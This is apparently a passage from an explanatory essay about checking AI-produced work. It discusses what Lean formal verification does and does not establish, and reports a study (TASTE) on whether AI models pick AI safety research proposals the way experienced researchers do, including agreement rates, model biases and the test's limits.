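Lean can check every step of a formal proof, so mathematicians can know the proof is correct even if they can barely read it.

The result of the computer's check does not depend on the proof's style or the name on it, so none of the three ways difficulty can raise a grade applies. Developers also avoid the legibility tax, at least for correctness, because people don't have to follow the proof to check it. People may still want to understand the proof to use its ideas elsewhere.

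But people do have to read the statement that the computer has proved. Ordinary words and symbols can mean something unexpected in Lean. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 and Lean will accept a proof that *a* − *b* is never negative. The proof is valid, but anyone who takes it as a fact about ordinary subtraction has misread it.

Other definitions are harder to check. In topology, the study of shapes, an "exotic" sphere can be matched to the ordinary sphere of the same dimension continuously but never smoothly. Two spheres count as smoothly the same if some smooth matching exists between them, even if their coordinates look different. If a careless definition required the coordinates themselves to agree, then an ordinary sphere with unusual coordinates would count as exotic, and proving that exotic spheres exist would be trivial. A topologist can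 rule out this mistake by reading the definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

*AI and Chiral Fermions*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, questions whether to trust the Lean checks reported for some AI-written proofs. It makes sense to ask exactly what Lean checked, because a formal proof of one claim in a paper doesn't cover the other claims or the author's explanation of why they matter.

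Hsu's paper shows the difference. If someone had formalised its key equation, Lean would presumably have accepted it. Trying to formalise the broader claim about nonlinear theories might have exposed the gap, because Lean would have required a proof. But formal checking couldn't have revealed that his test was measuring locality unless someone had thought to state and prove that too.

### Choosing between research proposals

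Many research decisions, such as which project to pursue, have no formal statement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose between proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers would. This matters for supervision because AI developers may want AI systems to do some of that research and help judge it.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues reported how often the preferences implied by these scores agreed with those of other researchers:

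| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final test | 77% |

The researchers agreed clearly more often than the 50% expected by chance only when they had discussed the proposals and felt confident. For the final test, Baig and colleagues also required the two scores to differ by at least two points, so the human figure of 77% applies to pairs that at least one researcher found easy to separate. On a more common measure, which covers only 50 of the 92 pairs, agreement was 83%.

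Of the 19 models Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' choices most often, at 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%. Each score has a margin of roughly 10 points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. If all 19 models had made choices unrelated to the researchers', the top score would probably still have been close to 60%. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it improved similarly when it scored proposals one at a time, which is some evidence of real ability.

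It made mistakes more often when both proposals were written for the same question. It matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs written for different questions, which leaves only about four matches on the 18 same-question pairs. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question improved models' results on the same-question pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs out of 18. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the order of the two proposals was reversed.

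These biases don't involve difficulty, but the researchers' discussions revealed some failures to understand the proposals. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found the text confusing. Baig and colleagues did not report whether confusing proposals got higher or lower scores, but they could check with their existing data by comparing those proposals' scores before and after the discussions.

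A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and argued that neither they nor the models had the resources to reach a considered opinion. More reading time might have raised agreement among the researchers, and web searches might have helped the models find relevant earlier work.

This test treats a researcher's preference as the correct answer, so even a model that agreed perfectly might not have chosen the better research. If researchers overrate proposals that sound sophisticated, a model can score well by doing the same. Eriksson could show that readers had made a mistake because everyone could agree that the irrelevant equation added nothing, but most research proposals can't be judged by an equally clear standard. Baig and colleagues mention other studies that compare ideas by the results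 of experiments. This is a firmer test, but the results come too late for someone deciding which experiment to run.

Being good at other work does not seem to be enough to do well on this test. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, yet both scored near chance here. With only 92 pairs, though, the test can't show much about how models compare.
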